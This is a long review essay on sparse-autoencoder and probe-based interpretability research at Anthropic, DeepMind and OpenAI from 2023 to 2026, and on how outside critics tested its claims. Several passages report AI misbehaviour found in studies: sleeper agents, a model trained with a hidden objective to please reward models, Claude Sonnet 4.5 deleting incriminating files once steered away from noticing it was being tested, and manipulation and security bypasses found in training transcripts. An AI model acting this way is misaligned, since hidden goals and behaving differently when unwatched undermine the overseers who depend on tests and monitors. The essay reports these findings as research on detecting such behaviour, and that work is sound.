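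The researchers suspected that this was too easy, so they tried 1,000 random directions, the best of which reached 95.3%. They also found that the sleeper agents represented the coming misbehaviour unusually prominently, perhaps because of how the researchers had trained it into them. A model that became deceptive on its own might not do this. The study therefore included some of the checks that Casper would soon find missing elsewhere, but it was about probes, not SAEs.

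At the end, Anthropic suggested building such classifiers on an SAE's latents instead, hoping they would be easier to train and understand and more reliable in new situations. It tested that idea six months later.

### Latents as classifiers

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which compared how well probes on latents and probes on raw activations distinguished harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents, and added biology text to the SAEs' training data. They trained the classifiers on machine-written prompts and tested them on several other sets, including one written by people.

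On the machine-written sets, latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better when the classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On the human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers were unsure why, but suspected that the classifier overfit because taking the highest values gave it about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt.

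The best result for latents came from prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as strings of characters. On these, the classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. DeepMind's team found the opposite in its harmful-intent test, where SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts. But Anthropic had kept the content of the prompts and changed their form, while DeepMind changed the jailbreaks and the sources of the prompts. The SAE behind Anthropic's result was also trained on a data mixture that was 90% biology.

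Kantamneni and colleagues attributed this study's small advantage for latents to a weak baseline. The Anthropic researchers had suggested letting the classifier learn which tokens mattered, but had not tried it.

They also used the latents to find a fault in their data. One latent that made the classifier predict "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words and italic headings. Such instructions were more common in the training set's harmless prompts than in its harmful ones. The researchers wrote three endings in that style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers, including the one that did not use latents, judged almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless.

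For comparison, the researchers looked for weaknesses using the individual activations with the largest weights in the ordinary classifier. This led them to polite endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled neither classifier very often. The latents were clearly better for finding weaknesses, but the baseline was poor, because a single activation is hard to interpret for the same reason that a single neuron is. A stronger baseline would have been to run the ordinary classifier as a whole over a large sample of text and look at where it responded, as Nanda later suggested to Kantamneni and Engels.

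In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on only the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or on the original activations. The researchers did not investigate further, but guessed that the SAE had made its latents too small, which left some of each feature in the remainder. Where latents did worse than the original activations, adding the remainder closed the gap.

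Bricken and colleagues compared latents with raw activations on a practical task, the kind of fair comparison Casper had asked for. They called raw activations a strong baseline that might be preferable when performance matters more than the specific benefits of latents. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like those a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Steering away from social bias

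Casper's criticism corresponds more closely to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published the same month, on 25 October. It dealt with whether latents are useful, whereas Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) from August had included ways to measure how interpretable they are. In the steering study, the researchers wrote that the Golden Gate Bridge example and others like it had been promising, but that they did not know whether steering would work reliably on quantitative tests or damage the model's other abilities.

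Anthropic researchers chose 29 latents related to social bias and political views and steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of them at strengths from −20 to 20. At each strength, they measured the model's general knowledge, its social biases, and its answers to questions about abortion and immigration. Steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to general knowledge, but beyond that range accuracy fell sharply for all 29 latents.

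Within the safe range, steering some latents had the effects their labels suggested. Steering towards a latent for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often. Steering towards one labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

Other effects would have been hard to predict. Steering towards a latent labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The anti-abortion latent changed the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while the immigration latent changed it by only 4. Anthropic explained that it had identified latents by the text that activates them, which does not guarantee a matching effect on what the model writes. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in AxBench three months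 later.

The study answered only half of Casper's criticism. It replaced anecdotes with measurements, but the researchers did not compare latents with steering vectors from labelled examples. In a few preliminary experiments on abortion and immigration, they found to their surprise that changing the prompt was about as effective and precise as steering. This result is important because changing a prompt costs almost nothing and an SAE for a large model is expensive, but Anthropic put it in an appendix and listed it under future work.

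*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), published by outside researchers in November, describes Anthropic's study as concurrent work with similar observations. It summarizes Anthropic's finding as a reduction in bias at the expense of performance. Anthropic called its results "mixed", which is a fairer summary because steering some latents reduced bias with little loss of performance.

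### Finding a hidden objective

In March 2025, two weeks before DeepMind announced that it was deprioritising SAEs, Anthropic published the auditing game that Marks later cited in his exchange with Nanda. Marks and his colleagues had trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, even where those systems were known to make mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

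Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tried to get the model to reveal the objective.

This was a much better test than a hand-picked demonstration because the teams did not choose the problem and could fail. But the teams with internal access also had the data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. To isolate what SAEs contributed, the test would have needed a team with the data but no access to the model's internals. An ordinary search of the data was later found to work well, which makes this missing comparison more important.

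Anthropic used the same kind of game in 2026 to test natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. According to mpt.solutions' *Claude was always thinking ahead now we can read it*, a blog post about the study, the researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor found the motive 12 to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. The study did include a baseline, but it consisted of other interpretability tools.

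### Cheap probes for monitoring

Anthropic tested linear probes on raw activations as an inexpensive way to catch jailbreaks, and did not test latents. It had been screening prompts with a separate AI model, which could add about 25% to the cost of running Claude. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to reduce this cost by reusing activations that Claude computes anyway.

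They trained probes on about 70,000 machine-written prompts and compared them with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier. The researchers explained that a little dangerous text is easily lost in a long prompt. Their better probe gave each token a score sₜ and kept a running average:

mₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 mₜ₋₁

The prompt's final score was the highest value that m reached. For example, if 20 tokens out of 2,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the plain average is below 0.06, but the running average rises to nearly 0.9 if those 20 tokens are consecutive.

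This probe added almost no compute and did about as well as a classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the main model. Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked better, matching a classifier that uses about 25% as much. The researchers also used the probe as a first filter, sending only the prompts it flagged to a larger classifier. If the probe uses 0.1% of the compute of a full-sized classifier and flags 5% of harmless prompts, the two together use 5.1% as much compute as running the full-sized classifier on every harmless prompt. In their tests, such combinations reduced compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

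The main weakness was that nobody had yet tried to fool these probes. The test data included 2,500 successful attacks by people, but the attackers had targeted other models and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

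In September 2025, Anthropic used interpretability to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, which Anthropic believed no company had done before for a frontier language model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, describes the results. The model behaved very well in safety tests, but it often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Anthropic wanted to know whether it would behave worse if it thought the situation was real.

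The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Some of the latents whose activity on test scenarios had increased most were about fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. The researchers then steered the model away from ten such latents and four contrastive vectors, one at a time. They made each contrastive vector by subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for another. One pair of prompts was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

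The main test used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence. Without steering, the model mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Steering with any of the vectors greatly reduced these mentions. The model misbehaved in 0 to 5% of the scenarios with most vectors and in 8 to 9% with the most effective ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% without steering.

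The researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength. The model still mentioned tests somewhat less often, but it never misbehaved. This control matters because strong enough steering in any direction might have damaged the model's judgement. The control does not rule this out, and Anthropic acknowledged that steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should.

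The effect also depended on the test. Steering produced one or a few bad actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in scenarios about financial crime. The rise from 0 to about 8% is therefore the largest effect in one set of scenarios, not a general estimate of how much better the model behaves when it suspects a test.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team cited this work as an example and said that the SAE latents had not done better than a simple contrastive vector. The published summary of Nanda's talk goes further and describes simple steering as more effective than complex methods.

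Anthropic's written account supports the weaker claim. Both kinds of vector were among the most effective, and the account does not rank them. Anthropic also singled out the latent for fake or suspicious content and the contrastive vector for fiction, because steering away from either one increased several kinds of bad behaviour in a separate set of longer conversations.

The experiment was also not designed to show which method was better. The researchers gave all the latents the same strength but let the strength of the contrastive vectors vary, and adjusted both by trial and error. They had found some of the latents by looking for ones that resembled the contrastive vectors, so the two groups were not independent. A contrastive vector still takes much less work to make, and anyone who already suspects that a model recognises tests can make one in minutes. The SAE was also useful for showing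 which concepts had become more active during training. Anthropic focused its investigation on awareness of tests because of that increase and because the model mentioned tests more and more often.

### Interpretability in the 2026 system cards

In 2026, Anthropic extended these investigations to more of a model's training. For the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), it searched training transcripts for unusually high activity in selected latents. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of unofficial notes on the card, lists cases of manipulation and security bypasses that the search found. In one case, a latent for guilt and shame became active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

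These cases show that the search can find bad behaviour in real training data, which is more useful than making a model talk about a bridge. To learn whether it finds anything a simpler monitor would miss, Anthropic would have to give the same transcripts to a language model or a linear probe and compare the results. There is no clear evidence that any of its 2026 system cards includes such a comparison.

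Anthropic has acknowledged that SAEs are hard to use in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, researchers picked out groups of relevant SAE latents using contrastive prompts, a simple method that had competed with SAEs in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments.

### Did Casper's criticism lead to these tests?

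The classifier study has the weakest link to Casper, because Anthropic proposed it in April 2024, before he published his predictions. His criticism may have affected how carefully the researchers treated the baseline, but they had already compared their probes with random directions in April.

The steering evaluation is more likely to have been a response to Casper's criticism. It came five months after his review and replaced striking examples with measurements, as he and several commenters had wanted. But Anthropic explained it as a natural next step after the May paper, which is plausible, since that paper's steering results raised the question of what else the method could do. Neither October study cites outside criticism as a reason, and no known public statement from Anthropic credits Casper or another outside critic for any of these tests, whereas DeepMind's team thanked him by name.

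Casper wrote that members of Anthropic's interpretability team already knew about the criticism, and that other researchers had been making the same point for most of a decade. His review therefore probably told them nothing new. It also means they published a major paper with almost no comparisons despite knowing about the problem. Public criticism from a respected researcher may have made such comparisons more urgent, but the published record can't show that.

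Anthropic also did not adopt Casper's list as a programme. The Manifold market was about whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Its creator resolved it as "no" in June 2025 after inviting objections. The standard was demanding, since it required five things Casper had thought unlikely. But the tests Anthropic published were mostly of its own design, and it continued to invest in dictionaries after they produced mixed results.

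## What Anthropic's papers said about their own limits, 2023 to 2026

When Casper complained in May 2024 that Anthropic oversold its SAE research, Anthropic had already published most of the objections. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had acknowledged, at least in part, all five of the defects that critics later emphasised. For four of them, outside researchers mainly measured a problem that Anthropic had described. On the fifth, how much dictionaries differ between training runs, outside work weakened an argument that Anthropic had made in favour of SAEs.

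### Five defects

| Defect | Anthropic first stated it | Outside demonstration | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | October 2023 | 2024: SAEs found 9 of 180 expected features in a model of the board game Othello | May 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary covered about 60% of London boroughs |
| Reconstruction error | October 2023 | 2024: removing what SAEs fail to reconstruct had unexpected effects | GPT-4 with reconstructed activations predicted text like a model trained with a tenth of the compute |
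| No ground truth | October 2023 | February 2025: newer SAE designs were no better for probing | February 2026: nearly random SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones |
| Dictionaries that differ between runs | October 2023, for two separate models | January 2025: two runs on one model shared about 30% of their latents | – |
| Reliance on selected examples | October 2023 | January 2025: SAEs steered poorly across hundreds of concepts | May 2025: better-chosen latents steered much better |

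#### Missing features

As Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, they kept finding new and rarer latents. They concluded that they had not found all the features in even a one-layer model. Robert Aizi, an outside researcher, later tested SAEs on a model trained on Othello games, where researchers can use the state of the board to list the features they expect.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explained why their dictionaries missed some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but many boroughs had no latent of their own. Whether a concept had one depended on how often the concept appeared in text. In a dictionary with N working latents, a concept that appeared about once in N tokens had a roughly even chance of having its own latent.

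The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but about 65% were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working latents. To reach concepts that appear once in a billion tokens, Anthropic would need about a billion, or 83 times as many. Templeton and colleagues expected the necessary training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, and compute depends on the product of the two. If the share of dead latents stayed the same, the larger dictionary would therefore take about 7,000 times as much compute. The researchers thought that finding all of the model's features would take much more compute than training the model had.

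A dictionary can sometimes represent a concept without a dedicated latent. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary for a single latent, perhaps to monitor a rare and dangerous subject, may not find one.

#### Reconstruction error

Bricken and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction and measured how much worse their model predicted text. The drop in performance was 21% as large as the drop from deleting the layer's output, so they reported that the SAE recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. Their largest SAE recovered 94.5%. They warned readers not to rely too much on these numbers.

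Such percentages overstate how good the reconstruction is, because deleting a layer does so much harm. Suppose that deleting a layer raises a model's loss from 2 to 7, while replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss only to 2.25. The SAE has recovered 95% of the layer's contribution, but models whose losses differ by 0.25 can have been trained with very different amounts of compute. In a forum post, Lucius Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best current SAEs usually makes a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. He thought that many people outside interpretability did not realise this, partly because of how SAE papers report their results. His figures are extrapolations, but the GPT-4 result is of the same order of magnitude.

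Wes Gurnee, then an outside researcher, studied what the reconstruction leaves out and called the errors "pathological" in the title of his 2024 post. Templeton and colleagues cite his results and a follow-up by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. In this case his finding did lead to new work at Anthropic, although the lab had already been measuring the error for its own reasons.

#### No ground truth

Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark" because they had no list of true features to check a dictionary against. They had tried to judge dictionaries by the total information needed to describe the sparse autoencoder and the data, but this measure did not generally match how interpretable the latents seemed.

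By May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had also found that standard measures could mislead. A different penalty for active latents improved their usual measures but made the latents less interpretable, and the team did not know why. Outside researchers later showed how widespread this problem was. Kantamneni and colleagues did so by probing with newer SAE designs, and Korznikov and colleagues did so with their nearly random SAEs.

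Anthropic had run its own randomisation test in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of the language model, rather than those of the SAE, and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. This showed that the dictionary for the trained model reflected more than patterns in the text. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a good score means a good dictionary, which the 2023 test did not establish.

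#### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If SAEs find a model's real features, two SAEs should find the same ones. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models that differed only in their random starting values, then trained an SAE on each. They matched each latent in the first SAE with the most similar one in the second. The median correlation between the activity of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as evidence that the features were real, or at least reproducible. For the weaker matches, they suggested that the SAEs might have divided up the same concepts differently or that the models might have learned different features.

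In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran a more direct test. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the SAEs' random starting values. In one experiment with 131,000 latents, the SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents. Since the model was the same, the differences must have come from the SAEs.

The two results are hard to compare, because one is the typical strength of the best match and the other is the share of latents that matched. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs of the type Anthropic had used in 2023 were more consistent than some newer ones. Even so, their result makes it harder to treat a dictionary as a list of the features a model really uses. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are just a convenient description.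 But they had offered agreement between dictionaries as a reason to lean towards the first view, and that reason is now weaker.

#### Selected examples

Bricken and colleagues said the latents they examined most closely were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Templeton and colleagues also chose their first four examples, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent, for their straightforward meanings, and said these were not representative.

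Both teams also examined random samples. In 2023, one author scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and zero for neurons. In 2024, the team used a language model to compare 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and the latents again did much better. The complaint about selection therefore does little to weaken the claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons.

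The demonstrations of steering are more open to criticism. Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison between SAE latents and contrastive vectors, using only a few examples for each vector. They could not interpret any of the vectors, and most did not steer the model as intended, even where latents did. They said it remained to be seen whether latents had a compelling advantage in practice. Later evidence is mostly against such an advantage. In AxBench, which used more labelled examples, contrastive vectors steered slightly better than SAEs. In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, vectors made from single pairs of prompts were among the most effective.

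### The hurdles that remained in July 2024

Two months after *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Chris Olah published *The Next Five Hurdles*, a note in Anthropic's monthly research update. He wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in mechanistic interpretability, but that there had since been very significant progress on it. He now saw five more hurdles to understanding neural networks mechanistically, and was optimistic because few people had worked on them and researchers could tackle them in parallel.

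The limitations section of the May paper had already described many of the same problems. Besides missing features, it listed features spread over several layers, superposition in the attention mechanism (the part of a model that moves information between tokens), misleading connections between features, and the sheer number of features and circuits to study. Templeton and colleagues considered the spread of features over layers a very fundamental problem that they did not yet know how to solve. The cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic published in March 2025 were partly an attempt to solve it, since each of their latents can contribute to several later layers. Anthropic had identified this limit in its own work, so outside criticism isn't needed to explain the change of method.

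In another note in the July update, Olah was more pessimistic about missing features. Anthropic's dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. He estimated that each neighbourhood contained at least a hundred such places, so the model probably had at least a hundred times as many features as Anthropic had found. He compared the rarest features to dark matter and thought it might be effectively impossible to find them without a breakthrough. These rare features could be the vast majority, though each would matter less because it is rarely active.

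The same update reported a test of how reliably latents activate when the concepts in their labels are present. Anthropic had usually checked the reverse, that the concept is present when the latent is active. For this test, researchers had Claude rate 160,000 short pieces of text for their relevance to four concepts from the May paper, then checked whether the matching latents were active. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the texts to test. The other three latents did not fit their labels perfectly, and there was some evidence that several latents together represented each broad topic. A monitor that tracks only one latent could therefore miss relevant text even if that latent's label seems right.

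### A definition that outside work changed

The July update also revises an earlier Anthropic statement in response to an outside paper. *Toy Models of Superposition* had defined a linear representation as one in which each feature corresponds to a direction. Josh Engels, later a lead author of the SAE-probing study, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that some features, such as days of the week, need more than one dimension. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days may form one continuous feature instead of seven separate ones.

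Olah wrote that this work had helped Anthropic realise that some of its writing was unclear. The old definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept only the second. Under the new definition, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and multiplying a feature's vector by a larger number makes the feature more intense. A feature with several dimensions can meet both conditions.

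Anthropic had raised the possibility of such features before the outside paper did. Bricken and colleagues discussed them in 2023, and Olah admitted that *Toy Models* had promised an appendix on them that never appeared. The outside paper led Anthropic to correct its definition in public. This correction was easy to make because Olah thought that most interpretability research could accommodate such features with few changes. The five defects in the table would all have been harder to fix.

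### What attribution graphs leave out

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. Its attribution graphs show which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular output. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin".

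Each attribution graph explains a single output and does not show whether the model would use the same steps on another prompt. In its March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explained why it is hard to move from single examples to a general account. When features share neurons, the weights that connect useful pairs of features also create accidental connections between others. Bricken and colleagues had reported an example in their 2023 paper. The Arabic-script latents in the two small models were active on nearly the same text, with a correlation of 0.91, and both made Arabic characters more likely to come next. But the correlation between their effects on all possible next tokens was only 0.23. Bricken and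 colleagues thought that most of this difference was interference, which a model with more capacity would not have had.

A general diagram of the model's connections would include this interference. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, and it leaves out most of the interference because few features are active on any one prompt. According to Olah and colleagues, this was Anthropic's main reason for studying attribution graphs. Limiting each graph to one prompt was therefore a deliberate compromise, and Anthropic had explained the interference problem in May 2024, before anyone outside could have criticised the graphs.

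### Two editions of the same paper

*Scaling Monosemanticity* first appeared on Anthropic's website on 21 May 2024. In May 2026, Anthropic posted a preprint edition that keeps the 2024 date but adds an abstract. The abstract ends with two limitations. The dictionaries leave out some of the model's features, and the researchers "lack rigorous methods" for checking whether the features they found reflect what the model computes.

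Templeton and colleagues had already reported the first limitation in 2024. They called their features an incomplete description of the model's internal representations and thought a complete set would probably be orders of magnitude larger.

The second is newly worded, but most of its substance appeared in the 2024 edition. Under the heading "Inability to Evaluate", the researchers explained that the training loss was only a proxy for interpretability, and that it was unclear whether improving it achieved what they really wanted. The abstract is blunter, and its emphasis shifts from whether people can interpret the features to whether the features reflect what the model actually computes. A dictionary could meet only the first standard if its latents had clear meanings but played little part in the model's behaviour.

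The limitations section is the same in both editions. Templeton and colleagues also kept the broad claim that Casper had objected to, that SAEs "produce interpretable features for large models". One passage was out of date by 2026. In it, they warn that a latent's effect on the model might differ from what its label suggests, and add that they have seen no evidence of this. Anthropic had found such evidence in its October 2024 steering study, where the latent labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias.

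The new abstract is therefore weak evidence that critics changed Anthropic's mind. A preprint normally needs an abstract, and Anthropic did not say why it chose this wording. The main change is that the limitation now appears on the first page, whereas in 2024 it came after dozens of examples. This addresses part of Casper's complaint, which was about the impression Anthropic's work gave as well as its accuracy.

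### What Anthropic's chief executive told the public

In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind announced that it was deprioritising SAE research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much more hopeful case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that recent progress had made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

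Amodei included some of his researchers' caveats. He wrote that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them. Researchers had traced only a few circuits, all by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. He also acknowledged a gap between the theory and its practical value.

But he left out the limits that bear most directly on his forecast. He did not mention that researchers had no rigorous way to check whether their features were right, which matters a lot for a diagnostic scan. He also did not mention the studies in which simpler methods had beaten SAEs. He cited the auditing game as a sign of progress because some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively, but those teams could also search the model's training data.

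Amodei also gave too high a figure when he wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million of them worked, and Amodei had apparently counted the dead ones too. Olah, one of the people he thanked for comments on drafts, had given the number of features as 13 million in July 2024. The error makes little difference to Amodei's argument, since either number is a small fraction of a billion, but it made the achievement sound almost three times as large as it was.

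Casper's complaint about overselling therefore applies better to Anthropic's public statements than to the limitations sections of its papers. Amodei's optimism rested mainly on the new work on circuits, which the negative results on SAEs had not tested directly, so he had some reason to be more hopeful than DeepMind's team. But his forecast went well beyond anything Anthropic's researchers had claimed in these papers. Templeton and colleagues had warned against inferring too much about safety from their results, and said it was important for Anthropic and others to be cautious about strong claims.

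## OpenAI moves from neuron explanations to sparse models

OpenAI took three approaches to interpretability between 2023 and 2025. It had GPT-4 write explanations of single neurons, then built a very large sparse autoencoder (SAE), and then trained small models with so few connections that people could follow their computations. Leo Gao is the only researcher who co-wrote the papers on all three. Outside researchers found serious faults in the neuron explanations and later in SAEs, but OpenAI gave other reasons for its new methods.

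### Explanations written by GPT-4

People had usually worked out what a neuron responds to by reading the texts that activate it, which is far too slow for a large model. In May 2023, OpenAI announced a way to automate this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) described the method in a paper with the same title. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* divides the method into three steps. First, GPT-4 reads texts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. It then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Finally, the researchers score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

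OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models.

OpenAI itself listed several limits. A neuron might represent many concepts, or one that people have no word for. The explanations covered what activates a neuron but not what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might make a capital letter more likely or count sentences. Because the explanations only described correlations, even one with a high score could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

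### An outside test of the best explanations

Four months later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the highest-scoring explanations. The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they collected sentences containing words that fitted the explanation and sentences containing words that activated the neuron.

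The neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fitted their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons (recall). One neuron was explained as "days of the week" but did not activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence. Random pairings of neurons and explanations scored zero, so the explanations did contain some information.

Huang and colleagues showed how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. OpenAI calculated each score from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose that a neuron responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 explains it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The score will reveal the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If a share p of all texts contain it, the probability of this is

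1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p at 0.1%, the mistake goes unnoticed about 99.5% of the time.

They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced some neurons' values with their values on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carried the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen by how closely their activity followed the concept. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

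OpenAI had already said that its explanations did not cover a neuron's effects, and this last result measured that gap. Readers learned more from the precision and recall figures. OpenAI had warned about unfamiliar text, but had also written that, according to GPT-4, explanations scoring 0.8 or more accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. An explanation can do that and still be wrong about half of the neuron's weaker activity, but few readers would have expected errors on this scale from the best 0.6% of the explanations.

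Huang and colleagues were all at Stanford University, and several of them later worked on AxBench. Before publishing, they discussed their evaluation framework with William Saunders and Henk Tillman, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper and whom they thanked for their help. The OpenAI team already knew of at least one of the faults. The contributions list in its May 2023 paper credits Gao with being the first to notice that explanations were too broad.

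### A dictionary for GPT-4

If neurons represent many concepts, better explanations of neurons will not solve the problem. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in activation space instead. They built on sparse autoencoder work by Anthropic and others, which they considered very promising, and trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

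They changed how an SAE keeps most of its latents at zero. Instead of penalising active latents, they kept only the k largest on each token:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

If the encoder produces 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 and k is 1, the latents are 0.8, 0 and 0. Training then only has to reduce the reconstruction error. Researchers can choose the number of active latents directly, and they avoid the usual penalty, which has the side effect of making every latent smaller than it should be.

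Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead latents. In OpenAI's experiments, up to 90% of latents died without intervention. The researchers prevented most of this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

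The researchers wrote that better reconstruction was not the real aim. A dictionary with an unlimited number of latents could reconstruct any activation perfectly with a single one, just by having a latent for every possible activation, and would explain nothing. They therefore proposed other measures of quality:

- Effect on predictions: how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.
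- Known concepts: how well the best single latent separates the examples in each of 61 classification tasks.
- Explanations: whether a simple pattern of words predicts when a latent is active, with both good precision and good recall.
- Concentrated effects: whether removing a latent changes the probabilities of a few possible next tokens or of very many.

The first of these produced the estimate that GPT-4 with reconstructed activations predicts text as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the older percentage measure, which Anthropic had used in 2023. OpenAI published both numbers and explained why the 98.2% score made the dictionary look better than it was.

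For the last measure, the researchers took the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens and calculated

(sum of absolute changes)² / (sum of squared changes)

This measure counts roughly how many tokens a latent affects. If one of four tokens changes by 1 and the rest do not change, the result is 1. If all four change by 1, it is 16/4 = 4. Removing a latent from a GPT-2 dictionary affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible tokens, compared with 60% for removing a single number from the model's activations.

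Dictionaries with more latents generally did better on these measures, but the comparisons with other methods were weak. On the 61 tasks, the researchers compared single latents only with single activations. They did not report how well a linear probe on all the activations would do. SAEs later compared poorly with such probes in a study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues admitted that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They also wrote that much more work was needed on practical uses and on which measures predict usefulness. So in June 2024 OpenAI had already published two of the main doubts about SAEs: that reconstruction error is a poor target and that nobody had shown which measures matter.

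### Training a model with few connections

In November 2025, OpenAI tried to prevent a model's computations from becoming entangled during training, rather than disentangling them afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which most of the weights are zero. This limits the number of connections in the model itself, whereas an SAE limits how many latents are active at once.

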